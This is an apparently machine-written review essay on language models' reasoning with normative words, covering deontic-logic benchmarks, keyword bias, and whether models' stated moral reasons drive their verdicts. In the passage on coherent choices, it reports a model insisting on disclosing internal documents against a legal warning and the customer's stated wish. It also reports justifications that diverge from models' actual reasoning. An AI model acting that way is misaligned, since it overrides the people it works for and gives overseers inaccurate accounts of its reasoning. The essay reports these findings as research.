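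Bad wording probably doesn't explain all the errors. The researchers list five ways of expressing permission, including "can choose to", "it is permissible to" and "you are allowed to". If all five were equally common, "can choose to" would appear in 12 of the 60 problems, but GPT-4o got 26 wrong.

Ordinary uses of "may" could explain some of the rest. A host who says "you may leave your shoes on" suggests that the guest may also take them off. A model that treats this suggestion as part of the meaning will reject the inference from "must" to "may". It will still accept "not permitted, so not obligatory", because "not permitted" doesn't suggest a choice. But this explanation is also incomplete, because "possible" similarly suggests "not certain", yet GPT-4o accepted "certain, so possible" 92% of the time.

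Software that checks compliance depends on the inference from "obligatory" to "permitted". *PolicyKG* (2026), which describes a system that uses language models to turn institutional policies into rules a program can check, adopts this inference as an axiom.

### Nonsense and implausible content

Each pattern came with different kinds of content. Congruent problems agree with common sense ("It is not obligatory to eat breakfast"), incongruent ones contradict it ("It is not obligatory to care for your children"), and nonsense ones use invented words ("It is not obligatory to flibbertigibbet"). The nonsense problems are especially useful because a model cannot have learned from its training text which duties go with an invented verb.

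GPT-4o scored 94% on congruent problems, 87% on nonsense and 72% on incongruent ones. This comparison is slightly unfair, since one of the hardest patterns, Ross's paradox, has no congruent problems. Leaving that pattern out raises the nonsense score to 91% and the incongruent score to 77%. All five models still did worse on incongruent problems than on congruent ones, by 4 to 17 points. (The paper's summary presents Phi-4 as an exception, but its detailed results show that the summary swapped that model's two scores.)

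GPT-4o's score on the nonsense problems is good evidence that its inferences with "must" and "may" don't depend on the acts being familiar. The drop on incongruent problems is a content effect, a tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. People show the same tendency, so the drop doesn't prove that a model lacks the concept of obligation, but it does mean that the model's evaluation of an act affects its reasoning about that act.

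Ozeki and colleagues also built matching problems with epistemic words, which concern what is certain or possible. They conclude that the models found normative reasoning harder on these one-step problems, since GPT-4o scored 84% on the normative set and 94% on the epistemic set. But only the normative set includes the patterns with "or". On the eight patterns that both sets share, GPT-4o scored 91% on the normative problems and 94% on the epistemic ones, and Llama 3.3 70B scored 92% on both. Some of the other models scored higher on the normative problems and others on the epistemic ones, so there is little sign of a general difficulty with normative words.

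### Free choice and Ross's paradox

The patterns with "or" are harder to score because ordinary speakers' judgments about them differ from standard deontic logic. In standard deontic logic, "you must do A" is true if A happens in every acceptable outcome, and "you may do A" is true if A happens in at least one.

Almost everyone who is told "you may have cake or fruit" infers that they may have cake. *Experimental Pragmatics with Machines* (2024) describes this inference, called free choice, as conveying that each option is open. The inference is invalid in standard deontic logic, where the sentence is true if at least one acceptable outcome includes cake or fruit, even if no acceptable outcome includes cake.

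In Ross's paradox, which Alf Ross published in 1941, the logic instead supports a conclusion that most people would reject. If you must post a letter, then every acceptable outcome includes posting it, and therefore includes posting it or burning it. The logic thus implies that you must post the letter or burn it, which sounds as though burning it would be enough.

Simply adding free choice to the logic makes everything permitted if anything is:

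1. You may sing.
2. So you may sing or steal. (This is valid in standard deontic logic.)
3. So you may steal. (This follows by free choice.)

*Is Free Choice Permission Admissible in Classical Deontic Logic?* (2019) concludes that classical deontic logic must restrict free choice permission or abandon it. Under one restriction, "you may do A or B" permits A only if nothing else forbids A. Ordinary speakers avoid the problem by rejecting step 2.

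The table shows how often the models in the 2025 study accepted each inference when they answered directly. The paper's appendix seems to have swapped the columns for the two inferences about permission, since it contradicts the main text and a worked example. The table corrects for this.

| Inference | Standard logic | Ordinary speakers | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o | Llama 8B | Llama 70B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
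| may do A or B, so may do A | reject | accept | 92% | 90% | 100% | 100% | 70% |
| may do A, so may do A or B | accept | reject | 53% | 43% | 73% | 100% | 0% |
| must do A, so must do A or B | accept | reject | 50% | 60% | 48% | 90% | 33% |

The models followed neither standard consistently. They usually accepted free choice, as people do, but most also accepted Ross's inference about half the time or more. Phi-4 came closest to ordinary speakers. Llama 3.3 70B accepted every permission problem of both kinds, so it accepted each kind of step in the argument from singing to stealing. The researchers presented each step separately, and the model might well have noticed the flaw if it had seen the whole argument.

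GPT-4o matched ordinary speakers on all three patterns when given a worked example of each. The examples probably showed the model which standard to use more than they taught it the meaning of "or". Ozeki and colleagues also warn that such gains may come from superficial pattern matching.

### Reasoning models

Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, lean much more towards formal logic. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (Ozeki, Ando and colleagues, 2026) compared four open-weight reasoning models with three ordinary chat models on 200 problems, which the models could answer with yes, no or undetermined. The table gives the share of answers that matched the researchers' view of how people reason in everyday life.

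| Inference | Everyday answer | Reasoning models | Chat models, step by step | Chat models, direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| may do A or B, so may do A | yes | 36% | 80% | 95% |
| must do A, so must do A or B | no | 13% | 50% | 3% |
| may do A, so may refrain from A | yes | 16% | 38% | 53% |

Two of the reasoning models share a pretrained model with one of the chat models, which helps to isolate the effect of the later training. When Qwen3's chat version reasoned step by step, it gave the everyday answer to 67% of problems where logic accepts an inference that people reject. Its reasoning version did so for 2.5%. (These problems include Ross's paradox and one non-normative pattern.)

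This does not show that the reasoning models misunderstand "may" and "must". The prompt asked whether one statement "follows from" another, and a trained logician might well take that to mean logical validity. The researchers tested this by telling the models which standard to use. Their measure of formalist bias, over all the problems where the standards disagree, is

bias = share of answers that match formal logic − share that match everyday reasoning

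| Model | No instruction | "Use strict formal logic" | "Consider what people would naturally infer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.75 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| Qwen3, reasoning version | 0.45 | 0.99 | −0.52 |

Qwen3 could therefore switch between the standards fairly well, but OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b still gave about as many formal answers as everyday ones when the prompt asked for everyday ones.

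The researchers wrote the everyday labels themselves and acknowledge that they have not yet checked them against human judgments at scale. The label for "may, so may refrain" is the most doubtful. In one problem, an athlete is allowed to wear compression gear, and the question is whether the athlete is allowed not to. Qwen3's chat version answered "undetermined" because the premise leaves this open, which was scored as a failure. The label also conflicts with "obligatory, so permitted". If both held without exception, "you must pay" would imply "you may pay", which would imply "you may refrain from paying". People avoid this contradiction by dropping the suggestion of a choice once they know about the duty.

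### Applying rules to cases

The patterns so far have a single premise, but people mostly use "must" to apply a rule to a case, which takes two. The 2025 study included 480 normative syllogisms, such as "All first-year students must submit assignments. Mia is a first-year student. So Mia must submit assignments." Nearly every model got all of these simple ones right.

Negation made the problems harder. Under the same rule, if Mia is not required to submit assignments, then she is not a first-year student. The models scored between 45% and 70% on problems like this. A tempting fallacy is to infer that Mia is not required to submit assignments because she is not a first-year student, when some other rule might require it. The appendix prints identical figures for this fallacy and another, but GPT-4o's overall score implies that it rejected this one only about 48% of the time.

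Some answers were marked wrong because of flaws in the test. The premises of one problem are that if you are invited to a wedding, it is customary to bring a gift, and that you are not required to bring one. The answer scored as correct is that you are not invited, but this doesn't follow, because a custom is not a requirement. Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4 rejected the inference and were marked wrong.

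The Wason selection task, which psychologists have used since the 1960s, is a more demanding test. Suppose the rule is "If blood is spilled, the nurse must wear gloves" and there are four cards: "blood", "no blood", "gloves" and "no gloves". Each card shows one half of a case and hides the other. To find violations, you must turn over "blood" and "no gloves". Fewer than 10% of people choose correctly when the rule is about letters and numbers, but people do much better with rules like the one about gloves.

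*Evaluation of Deontic Conditional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Abe, Ozeki et al., 2026) tested nine open-weight models on 160 such problems, half with normative rules and half with arbitrary descriptive ones. Every model did better on the normative rules. The reasoning models gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 32B scored 100% and 99% on them, compared with 70% and 60% on the descriptive rules. The word "must" may not explain the difference, because the descriptive rules also differ in pairing unrelated things, such as odd numbers and uppercase letters. Testing models on normative rules about invented acts would separate the two explanations.

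The errors give more direct evidence of surface relatedness. Llama 3.3 70B, answering without reasoning, always chose the card that broke the rule when the rule named what was on the card. For example, given an invented rule that the nurse must not wear rings, it would choose "rings". When the rule said "must wear gloves", it chose the correct card, "no gloves", only 48% of the time and often chose "gloves" instead. Psychologists call this matching bias, a tendency to pick whatever the rule names and ignore negation. On normative rules, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3 32B showed no sign of this bias.

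*DeonticBench* (Dou, Brena and colleagues, 2026) contains 6,232 tasks that require a model to apply real tax law, housing law, immigration rules or airline baggage policies. The best score on the hardest tax calculations was 44%. *DAR* (Dou, Jurayj and colleagues, 2026) let models search the statute with software tools instead of reading it all at once. GPT-5.2's score on these calculations rose from 30% to 60%, while that of the smaller Qwen3.5-35B fell from 34% to 11%. These tasks also require a model to find the right clause and do arithmetic, so the low scores are weak evidence about how well it understands "must". Newer models have since replaced all of those tested.

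### When "must" appears in a sentence

In *Deontological Keyword Bias*, Park, Lee and Choi (2025) tested whether models judge that a sentence expresses an obligation whenever it contains a word like "must". They took about 445 sentences from each of two parts of ETHICS and made versions with "must", "ought to", "should" or "have to". For example, "I put extra protein powder in my daughter's shake after her run" became "I ought to put extra protein powder...". They then asked seven models from 2024 whether each sentence "is deontic", meaning that it concerns duty.

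GPT-4o answered yes for 2% of everyday sentences like this one without the added words and 98% with them. The researchers also asked 100 people to rate how strongly the context implied an obligation in a few sentences.

| Rating of everyday sentences | Without "must" | With "must" |
|---|---|---|
| people | 1.90 | 3.33 |
| GPT-4o | 0.10 | 4.90 |

Park and colleagues conclude that models react to the keyword and give too little weight to context. The difference between GPT-4o and people is large, but the two sets of ratings may not be comparable. The paper gives the scale as 0 to 5 in one place and 1 to 5 in another, and an average of 0.10 is impossible on a scale that starts at 1. Each person also rated only two everyday sentences, with and without "must".

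A bigger problem is that the main question was about what the context implied, which may have led people to consider whether the narrator really had a duty. "I play with the boy's cars" reports what someone does, while "I must play with the boy's cars" says that they have to. A competent speaker who knows the term would call the second sentence deontic, whether or not the duty is real.

GPT-4o also answered yes for 98% of the everyday sentences with "must not" or a similar phrase. The researchers count this as more evidence of the bias, but "I must not play with the boy's cars" does state an obligation, which is not to play with them. Answering yes here is quite unlike overlooking the "not" in "he should not rob the store".

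If the models were simply answering the question as asked, then changing the question should change their answers. Park and colleagues tried two other wordings:

- Asking whether the sentence "is an obligation" left the effect in place. This wording is still ambiguous between stating a duty and there being one.
- Asking whether the sentence "mandates compliance in all cases" brought the everyday sentences close to zero for GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Exaone 8B, with or without the keywords. Other models still said yes more often when the keywords were present.

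GPT-4o therefore seems to have interpreted the original question reasonably, while some of the other models look biased towards the keyword. However, the strict wording is very hard to satisfy, because even real duties usually have exceptions.

Worked examples show the models which sense of "obligation" the researchers mean. One labels "Employees must follow safety protocols in the laboratory" as an obligation, and another labels "Employees have to relax and watch a movie tonight!" as not one. After one example of each kind, GPT-4o's rate of yes answers on everyday sentences with keywords fell from 62% to 8%. The 62% is lower than the earlier 98%, so the prompt's setup clearly matters too. Across six models, the average fell from 88% to 41% with four examples, and to 28% when the prompt also asked for reasoning. The average stayed at about 95% for sentences about the duties of a role, such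 as a parent's, which the researchers count as real obligations.

Reasoning without examples helped much less. GPT-4o mini still answered yes for at least 94% of the everyday sentences with each of the three kinds of reasoning prompt. This would make sense if the question was ambiguous to the model, since more reasoning does not reveal which meaning the researcher intended. It would also fit a reaction to the keyword regardless of context, like that of the sparse features that respond to "morally" whatever the case.

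Another of the researchers' experiments comes closest to testing inference. They wrote 110 scenarios in which something prevents a person from meeting an obligation. For example, a volunteer has promised to help at a food bank on Saturday, but a family emergency calls them out of town that morning. The models had to say whether the person was still obligated. Adding "must" to the scenarios changed the answers only slightly and in no consistent direction. So even models that label nearly every sentence with "must" as deontic do not treat the word as settling what someone has to do when circumstances change.

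## Whether models' reasons support their moral verdicts

A chatbot asked why Maya was wrong to read the diary will probably mention privacy and trust. Those are good reasons, but they may not be why the model reached its verdict. People sometimes decide on a hunch and think of an argument afterwards, and a language model could do the same because it has learned from a vast number of other people's arguments. Most studies of models' stated reasons check whether the reasons are good, which is much easier than finding out whether they affected the verdict.

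A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Julia Haas, Joshua May and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities proposes a roadmap for evaluating moral competence in language models. According to UAB Reporter (2026), the news service of May's university, they distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them on the basis of morally relevant considerations.

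Noam Chomsky distinguished competence, a speaker's knowledge of a language, from performance, the use they make of it. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, point out that we often explain a person's performance by their competence, but that this inference is unreliable for a language model. Haas and colleagues call this difficulty the facsimile problem. A model's answer may come from reasoning about the case, or it may reproduce patterns of moral reasoning from the training text, and the two can look the same.

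They propose several kinds of test:

- New questions that models cannot have seen, written so that the obvious answer is wrong. One example involves artificial insemination and tangled family relations, presumably because a model that matches familiar patterns might mistake the case for incest.
- The same scenario in different wordings and answer formats. Models sometimes give opposite answers to the same question when it changes from multiple choice to a short open answer.
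- Scenarios with details that researchers can swap, some relevant and some not. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong, but not when planning a surprise party, while it makes no difference whether the lie is told on a Monday or a Tuesday.
- Tests for particular cultures, because some norms vary between them.

Researchers can already do much to check whether models' reasons support their moral verdicts by using paraphrase tests and minimal pairs. GPT-4o-mini is a clear case of performance without competence, because it approved of freeing the rightly convicted almost as strongly as freeing the wrongly convicted.

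### High-minded reasons for every dilemma

In *Reasoning or Rhetoric?*, Kasat, Singh and colleagues (2026) looked at the reasons 13 models gave for their answers to six classic dilemmas, including the trolley problem and the Heinz dilemma, about a man who could steal a drug to save his dying wife. The models gave more than 600 answers, either directly, step by step, or in the role of a moral philosopher.

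Other language models then sorted the answers into psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's six stages of moral development. Kohlberg thought that moral reasoning develops from avoiding punishment (stage 1), through following social rules (stage 4), to applying universal ethical principles (stage 6).

| Stage of the reasons given | Models | Typical for people |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 4% | about 30% |
| 4 | 10% | about 50% |
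| 5 and 6 | 86% | about 20% |

Even the 8-billion-parameter Ministral averaged stage 5.17, and the averages for the six dilemmas differed by only a third of a stage. Kasat and colleagues call this "moral ventriloquism" and suggest that chat training teaches models the language of mature moral reasoning without the development that produces it in people.

The scores show that the models have a characteristic style of moral justification, but reasoning could still lie behind it, because a stage records what kind of principle someone cites, not how well they apply it. A philosopher who defended stealing the drug by appeal to the right to life, and keeping a promise by appeal to mutual respect, would score 5 or 6 on both answers, however closely they had attended to each case. There is also little reason to expect a model trained on adults' writing to pass through the stages of childhood. Kasat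 and colleagues acknowledge that the highest stages closely resemble what chat training rewards, and that the models that did the scoring had that training too.

The study's other main finding was that reasons and choices broadly matched in most models, but some models gave stage 5 or 6 reasons for choices that fitted stage 3 or 4. The gap was largest in GPT-OSS-120B, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen3-80B, and smallest in two large reasoning models, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen3-235B.

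This mismatch does not by itself show that a model's reasons conflict with its choice, because Kohlberg's stages classify reasons, not acts. A man might refuse to steal the drug from fear of prison, from respect for the law, or on the principle that nobody may override another person's rights, so his refusal alone is not enough to assign him a stage. To show a conflict, a researcher would need to find that the model's reasons favour the option it rejected.

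Harvard's Ash Center describes another apparent mismatch, in which models said that tragic trade-offs were difficult but resolved them in almost exactly the same way every time. People who are truly undecided choose roughly at random, so the researchers describe the models as "shedding crocodile tears". This consistency is evidence against a model's claim that it cannot decide, but much weaker evidence against a claim that the choice is painful. A parent might always save their own child before a stranger's and still find the choice terrible.

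### Noticing what matters

Test cases usually leave out irrelevant details, use words such as "steal" and "betray", and end with a question, so most of the moral analysis has already been done. Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025), in *Discerning What Matters*, tested how much this preparation helps. For each case, six models and a group of lay people had to list the morally relevant features, give them weights adding up to 100, explain why each one mattered, reach a judgment, and say what else they would want to know.

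The first experiment used 12 published vignettes. In the second, the researchers took 12 cases from an unpublished collection, used GPT-4o to remove morally loaded language, and left the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. An invented example would be a long account of a family lunch that mentions the weather, the new curtains and, in passing, a form the grandmother signed without her glasses.

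Nearly 600 people judged each set of answers by comparing them in pairs. A statistical model, the Bradley–Terry model, turned the comparisons into a strength β for each source of answers, such that

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(β_A − β_B)))

Converting the published strengths into probabilities shows how often people should prefer each model's list of relevant features to the lay person's.

| Model | Published cases | New, cluttered cases |
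|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | no clear difference |
| o1 | 56% | no clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 54% | 47% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 53% | 41% |
| Llama 3.3 | no clear difference | no clear difference |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | no clear difference | 45% |

Kilov and colleagues call this a striking reversal. The direction is fairly clear, but the differences are modest. The three models that scored below lay people were 3 to 9 percentage points lower. In the second experiment, no model differed clearly from lay people in explaining why features mattered or in reaching a conclusion. Professional philosophers, who took part only in that experiment, were no better than lay people at any of the five tasks.

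The cases in the second experiment were both new and more cluttered, so either change could explain the decline. The models may have done better in the first experiment because they had seen its published vignettes in training, or they may have struggled in the second to pick out facts that no loaded word marked. In both experiments, the researchers compared the best of several human answers to each case with only the first answer from each model. This made the human baseline rather strong, but it doesn't explain the change between the experiments.

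The measure is a bigger limitation. The assessors judged how good an answer looked, and a fluent imitation of moral reasoning could look very good. If they could not tell a philosopher's answer from a lay person's, they may not have been able to tell reasoning from an imitation of it either. A strength of the second experiment is that it removes the cues an imitation would depend on. A model that recognises moral problems by their vocabulary, as the sparse features that responded to "morally" seemed to do, should do badly on the family lunch case.

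In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar similarly argue that existing evaluations focus too much on whether models match human judgments.

### Knowing the considerations and using them

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee and colleagues, 2025) scored models' moral reasoning rather than their verdicts. Philosophers wrote a rubric for each of 1,000 moral dilemmas, listing what a good analysis would include, and an automatic judge checked each model's answer against it. *How LLMs Reason About Morality (Not Like You)* reports that, across all the models, answers met 77.5% of the criteria about avoiding harmful advice but only 41.5% of those about weighing competing considerations and justifying the trade-off. The lower score is the relevant one here, because a list of considerations does not support a verdict unless the answer connects them to it.

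Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, think the low scores mostly reflect the task. Nobody puts every relevant consideration into one open-ended answer, so they had models write the rubrics, as the philosophers had done. The table shows how much of the human rubrics each model covered on a sample of 100 dilemmas.

| Model | In its answer to the dilemma | In its own rubric |
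|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71% | 89% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68% | 88% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 84% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54% | 86% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 54% | 81% |

This is good evidence that models can list more considerations when asked than they include in open-ended answers. The last two rows make this ability harder to interpret. A model with 3 billion parameters covers 81% of the considerations philosophers thought of, so either those considerations are common knowledge or the automatic judge accepts matches too easily. Generic entries such as "considers the effects on everyone involved" would fit almost any dilemma. Scoring each model's rubric against the human rubric for a different dilemma would show how much of the 81% comes from such entries.

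Zhu and Lazar also counted the considerations that appeared only in the models' rubrics or only in the humans'. Across 100 cases, there were 5,748 in the models' rubrics and 2,542 in the humans'. About four fifths of the difference came under two headings, one for practical wisdom or framing and the other for epistemic humility. Many of these considerations are features of a good essay on any subject, such as a balanced presentation or a clear link between reasoning and conclusion, and Zhu and Lazar grant that some philosophers would not count them as moral considerations. The counts for consequences, harms and benefits were nearly equal, with 878 for the models and 917 for the humans.

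Finally, they argue that many human criteria were too specific. Under MoReBench's own instructions, a criterion should describe what most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 judged that 44% of the criteria broke this rule and rewrote them, with Gemini 3.1 Pro checking the changes. The average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3.

Some of the original criteria seem unfair, such as those that demanded several things at once. But a looser criterion is bound to be easier to meet, and the looser version hardly separates the models, with Gemma 3 4B scoring 89.0 and Claude Opus 4.6 scoring 90.2. Zhu and Lazar also note that some demanding criteria required an answer to identify a consideration and explain how it affects the overall reasoning. If such a criterion were rewritten so that naming the consideration was enough, it would no longer test whether the reason supports the verdict.

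Much of the disagreement over MoReBench therefore comes from task format. Models come close to meeting the philosophers' rubrics when asked to list considerations, but they leave out many of those considerations when asked to answer the dilemma. Chiu and colleagues found that neither a model's size nor its scores in maths, code and science predicted its MoReBench score, which would make sense if the score depended mostly on how the model had learned to write an answer.

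Format does not explain away Kilov and colleagues' result in the same way. Lazar is an author of both papers, and the reply is that a model could write good rubrics and still fail in messier settings where it has to discern what matters for itself. MoReBench's dilemmas are carefully prepared, like the published vignettes on which models also did well. A better reason to doubt the result is that all six models Kilov and colleagues tested have since been replaced. According to the Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, today's systems probably reason about morality better than the median person, and critics should judge them by the best models with reasoning switched on. Rerunning the cluttered cases on such models would test fairly directly whether the result still holds.

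### The same verdict for different motives

A model can agree with people about who behaved well but disagree about why. *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models* compared five models with people from an earlier study. In the scenario, a doctor learns that a colleague has billed an insurer for treatments that never happened. The doctor either says nothing or tells the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. Raters scored the doctor's character and possible motives from 1 to 6. The table shows how much the average rating changed when the doctor reported the fraud instead of staying silent. The human ratings come from the smaller of two samples (125 people).

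| What raters scored | People | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Llama 3.1 8B | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| good character | +1.23 | +1.12 | +2.27 | +2.21 | +0.62 | +2.61 |
| acted from duty | +2.55 | +1.74 | +3.62 | +4.95 | +0.62 | +3.93 |
| wanted to help others | −0.01 | +1.74 | +2.60 | +2.15 | +0.65 | +3.52 |
| acted from self-interest | −0.80 | −1.06 | −0.73 | −2.76 | −0.31 | −3.07 |
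| wanted to harm the colleague | +0.66 | −0.20 | −0.15 | +0.49 | +0.26 | −0.38 |

People and all five models judged the doctor who reported the fraud more favourably. People considered this doctor dutiful but no keener to help others, and suspected slightly more hostility towards the colleague. All five models judged the doctor keener to help, and most attributed little or no extra hostility to the doctor.

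The models' disagreement with the human average matters for anyone who wants to use models as stand-ins for people in surveys, but it is weaker evidence that the models lack good reasons for their verdicts. The story does not reveal the doctor's motives, and it is reasonable to suppose that the doctor reported the fraud to protect an insurer or its customers. A person who disagreed with the average in the same way would not seem to be imitating moral judgment.

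The correlations between ratings are more relevant. The more people thought that the doctor wanted to harm the colleague, the worse they rated the doctor's character, as one would expect if they counted hostility against it. This correlation was weaker in four of the five models, and almost absent in some. A model that treats malice as irrelevant to character is missing a connection that competent speakers make. But the models' ratings clustered towards the top of the scale, which can weaken a correlation by itself. Each set of ratings also came from a single response, so nobody knows whether the motive rating influenced the character rating in models or in people.

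### Coherent choices

Two papers from September 2026, both by a team at the Aithos Research Foundation in Amsterdam, propose ways to test moral competence without deciding which verdicts are right. In *Moral Competence Before Moral Content*, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans (2026) ignore stated reasons and look only at choices. They put nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in the role of an agent that must either act or hold back. In one scenario the agent detects a chemical leak but has instructions to wait for legal review. In another it could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer, and in the third a customer asks how a financial company uses personal data. They score four properties:

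- Stability: rewording the scenario should not change the choice.
- Monotonicity: as one relevant quantity grows, such as the harm from the leak, the rate of acting may rise, fall or stay level, but should not go back and forth.
- Decisiveness: repeated runs of the same prompt should give the same choice. If p is the share of runs in which the model acts, the score is 1 minus four times the average of p(1 − p), so a coin-flipper gets 0.
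- Pareto viability: when everyone affected prefers one option and those in authority permit it, the model should take it.

The overall score is the geometric mean of the four property scores, so a model that scores zero on one property gets zero overall. This catches a model that always acts. It would get full marks on the first three properties, but it would be right in only half of the settled cases, which counts as zero on the fourth.

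No model met all four conditions in all three scenarios. Overall scores ranged from 0.53 for GPT-5.4 to 0.75 for Kimi K2.6. Rewording could change a model's choices drastically. Models that did well in one scenario often did not do well in another. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, scored 0.99 on the leak and 0.21 on the data question.

Monotonicity was the exception, with scores of at least 0.9 in 22 of 27 combinations of model and scenario. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the customer's upgrade 96% of the time when it cost almost nothing and 2% of the time when it cost half a monthly pension, as one would expect if price were a reason for the choice. On the data question, however, Claude almost always disclosed the details itself. In some runs it insisted on doing so even when the reasons for disclosing no longer applied, because the legal team had warned that the internal documents contained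 errors and the customer had said they would rather read the policy online.

Libert and colleagues conclude that agents built on language models are not yet the kind of thing that alignment can apply to, but three scripted scenarios are weak evidence for such a broad claim. Their decisiveness score is also questionable, because both options in the unsettled cases are defensible by design, and an undecided judge might well vary between them. The score is highest when a model's choices are uniform, whereas the Ash Center's researchers treated near-uniform choices as a sign of faked deliberation. Neither uniform nor varied choices show much unless we know the model's reasons for them.

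### Defending a verdict under questioning

Henselmans, Prinzhorn and Libert (2026), in *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis*, tested the same nine models on how well they defended their verdicts. They used 200 of MoralChoice's ambiguous dilemmas, and for each one:

1. The model gives a verdict. The researchers separate the reasoning it wrote beforehand from the justification it gave with the verdict.
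2. A judge model identifies the main type of argument in each, such as an argument from consequences, and adapts the critical questions that argumentation theorists attach to that type. For an argument from consequences, one such question is how likely the consequences are.
3. The model answers the questions.
4. Two judge models score whether its claims are acceptable, whether they are relevant, and whether they give sufficient grounds for the conclusion.

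GPT-5.4 failed at least one criterion in only 1% of its defences, and six other models in 3% to 13%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 failed in about half, mostly because they qualified their claims so heavily that too little support remained. Models rarely contradicted outright or abandoned their original argument (2.1% overall). A heavily qualified answer may sometimes have been the right one on these ambiguous dilemmas, and the researchers accept that their scoring cannot distinguish a justified concession from an evasion.

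Henselmans and colleagues argue that a model that only copied the surface of moral arguments should fail when someone challenges the individual steps. They conclude that their results disconfirm the strong form of the facsimile hypothesis for this set of dilemmas. The results do rule out a very crude facsimile. But a model could answer the challenges well even if its verdict did not rest on its reasons, just as a skilled advocate can defend a verdict reached by tossing a coin. The critical questions are also standard ones that a model could have seen many times in training. A useful control would be to make each model defend the option it rejected. If it did so equally well, the test would be measuring skill in argument, not whether the verdict rested on the reasons.

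Comparing the models' justifications with their earlier reasoning gives a more direct hint that the justifications do not simply report how the models reached their verdicts. The main type of argument differed between the two in 20% to 42% of dilemmas, depending on the model. Arguments from consequences made up about 8% of the reasoning and 16% of the justifications. Some of this difference may be noise, because a single judge model had to pick one main type from texts that could easily contain several, and it saw only a summary of the reasoning for two of the models. The earlier reasoning may also not be the real basis of the verdict. Kasat and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2025 which found that models' written reasoning often leaves out what influenced the answer.

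Together, the Aithos papers suggest that defending verdicts and making coherent ones are separate skills. GPT-5.4 defended its verdicts best of the nine models and scored lowest for coherent choices, although the two tests used different cases.

A better test for a facsimile would connect reasons to verdicts by changing the case so that the model's stated reason no longer holds. Suppose a model condemns Maya for reading her flatmate's diary because the flatmate had not agreed to it. In a new version, the flatmate has agreed. If the model still condemns Maya and now objects that diaries are private, its verdict probably didn't depend on its first reason. Because an act can be wrong for several independent reasons, the researcher would have to remove the model's stated reasons both one at a time and all together. The researcher would also have to remove details the model never mentioned, which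 should not change the verdict. The cases would need to be new and cluttered, like those in Kilov and colleagues' second experiment, because a model may have learned from its training text how the verdict changes in a familiar story.

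## Whether correct use can show a grasp of normative words

A model that passed every test described so far would use words such as "must" and "wrong" much as a competent speaker does. Philosophers disagree about whether it would also grasp these words, partly because they often conflate two claims.

One claim is that the model's use of a word fits the inferences the word licenses, which tests of inferential competence measure. The other claim concerns commitment. Someone who says you must return the car and then denies that you may return it has made a mistake, and other people can hold them to what they said. *If God Looked Into AIs* (Sambrotta, 2023) describes the difference between these claims as the difference between having dispositions to infer and binding ourselves by norms.

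A speaker can be committed to what a normative word implies without having the duty it describes. For example, an anthropologist who reports that a village's hunters must not eat a certain bird has no duty to avoid the bird, but is committed to denying that the village allows them to eat it.

### Learning morality from text

Pock, Ye and Moore (2023), in *LLMs grasp morality in concept*, argue that models grasp morality before any developer trains them to behave well. On their theory of meaning, a sign picks out an object by means of a concept, and a thing's concept consists of everything it signifies and everything that signifies it. The concept of fairness, for example, includes links to impartiality and to standards for judging behaviour. In a language model, the sign is the text so far and the object is the next token. In an example from a poster by Pock and colleagues, "stealing is"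 leads to "bad" through a common moral judgment and to "taking others' property" through the practice of giving definitions.

Their argument has four main steps:

1. Values such as fairness are social objects, which a society makes through its talk and its disagreements.
2. For values, people treat language as the best guide to the truth. Many horrible acts have been done in the name of good values, so what people write about how a value should work is a better guide than what they do.
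3. A model trained on enough text reproduces the structure of this talk.
4. The model therefore grasps the concept of morality.

The poster avoids the question of whether models have intentions by asking only whether they have relations between signs and objects. It acknowledges that training text leaves out cultures with mainly oral traditions, and that models may not grasp the "content" of morality, only its social structure.

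The third step has some empirical support, since Alizadeh and colleagues recovered people's moral judgments from pretrained models without human labels. The second step is weaker, because "wrong" also has a role in actions such as refraining and apologising, which text only describes.

The definition of grasping a concept is also very easy to satisfy. If any relation between words counts, then GloVe's link between "small" and "large" is part of a concept too, and a model could produce "bad" after "stealing is" from surface relatedness alone. The theory leaves little room for a model to be mistaken. Pock and colleagues imagine a system that judges "helping a friend spread fake news" morally unproblematic, and suggest that this might reveal a real system of moral meaning in society. If an odd verdict can always accurately reflect somebody's morality, no verdict can show that a model has failed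 to grasp the concept.

### Inferentialism applied to models

Arai and Tsugawa say less about morality and more about inference. They point out that ordinary reasoning rarely uses logical rules. People go straight from "this is an apple" to "this is a fruit", without the premise that all apples are fruit. Philosophers call this material inference. Models learn such inferences from the way people use words rather than from programmed rules, and inferentialists think words get their meanings in roughly the same way.

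Jerry Fodor and Ernie Lepore objected to this kind of theory in 1991. If every accepted inference contributes to meaning, then "brown cows are dangerous" becomes part of what "brown cow" means, although neither "brown" nor "cow" has anything to do with danger. Arai and Tsugawa reply that the objection requires a clear distinction between truths of meaning and truths of fact, which W. V. Quine had challenged in 1951. A model also receives both kinds of truth as text, with no label showing which is which.

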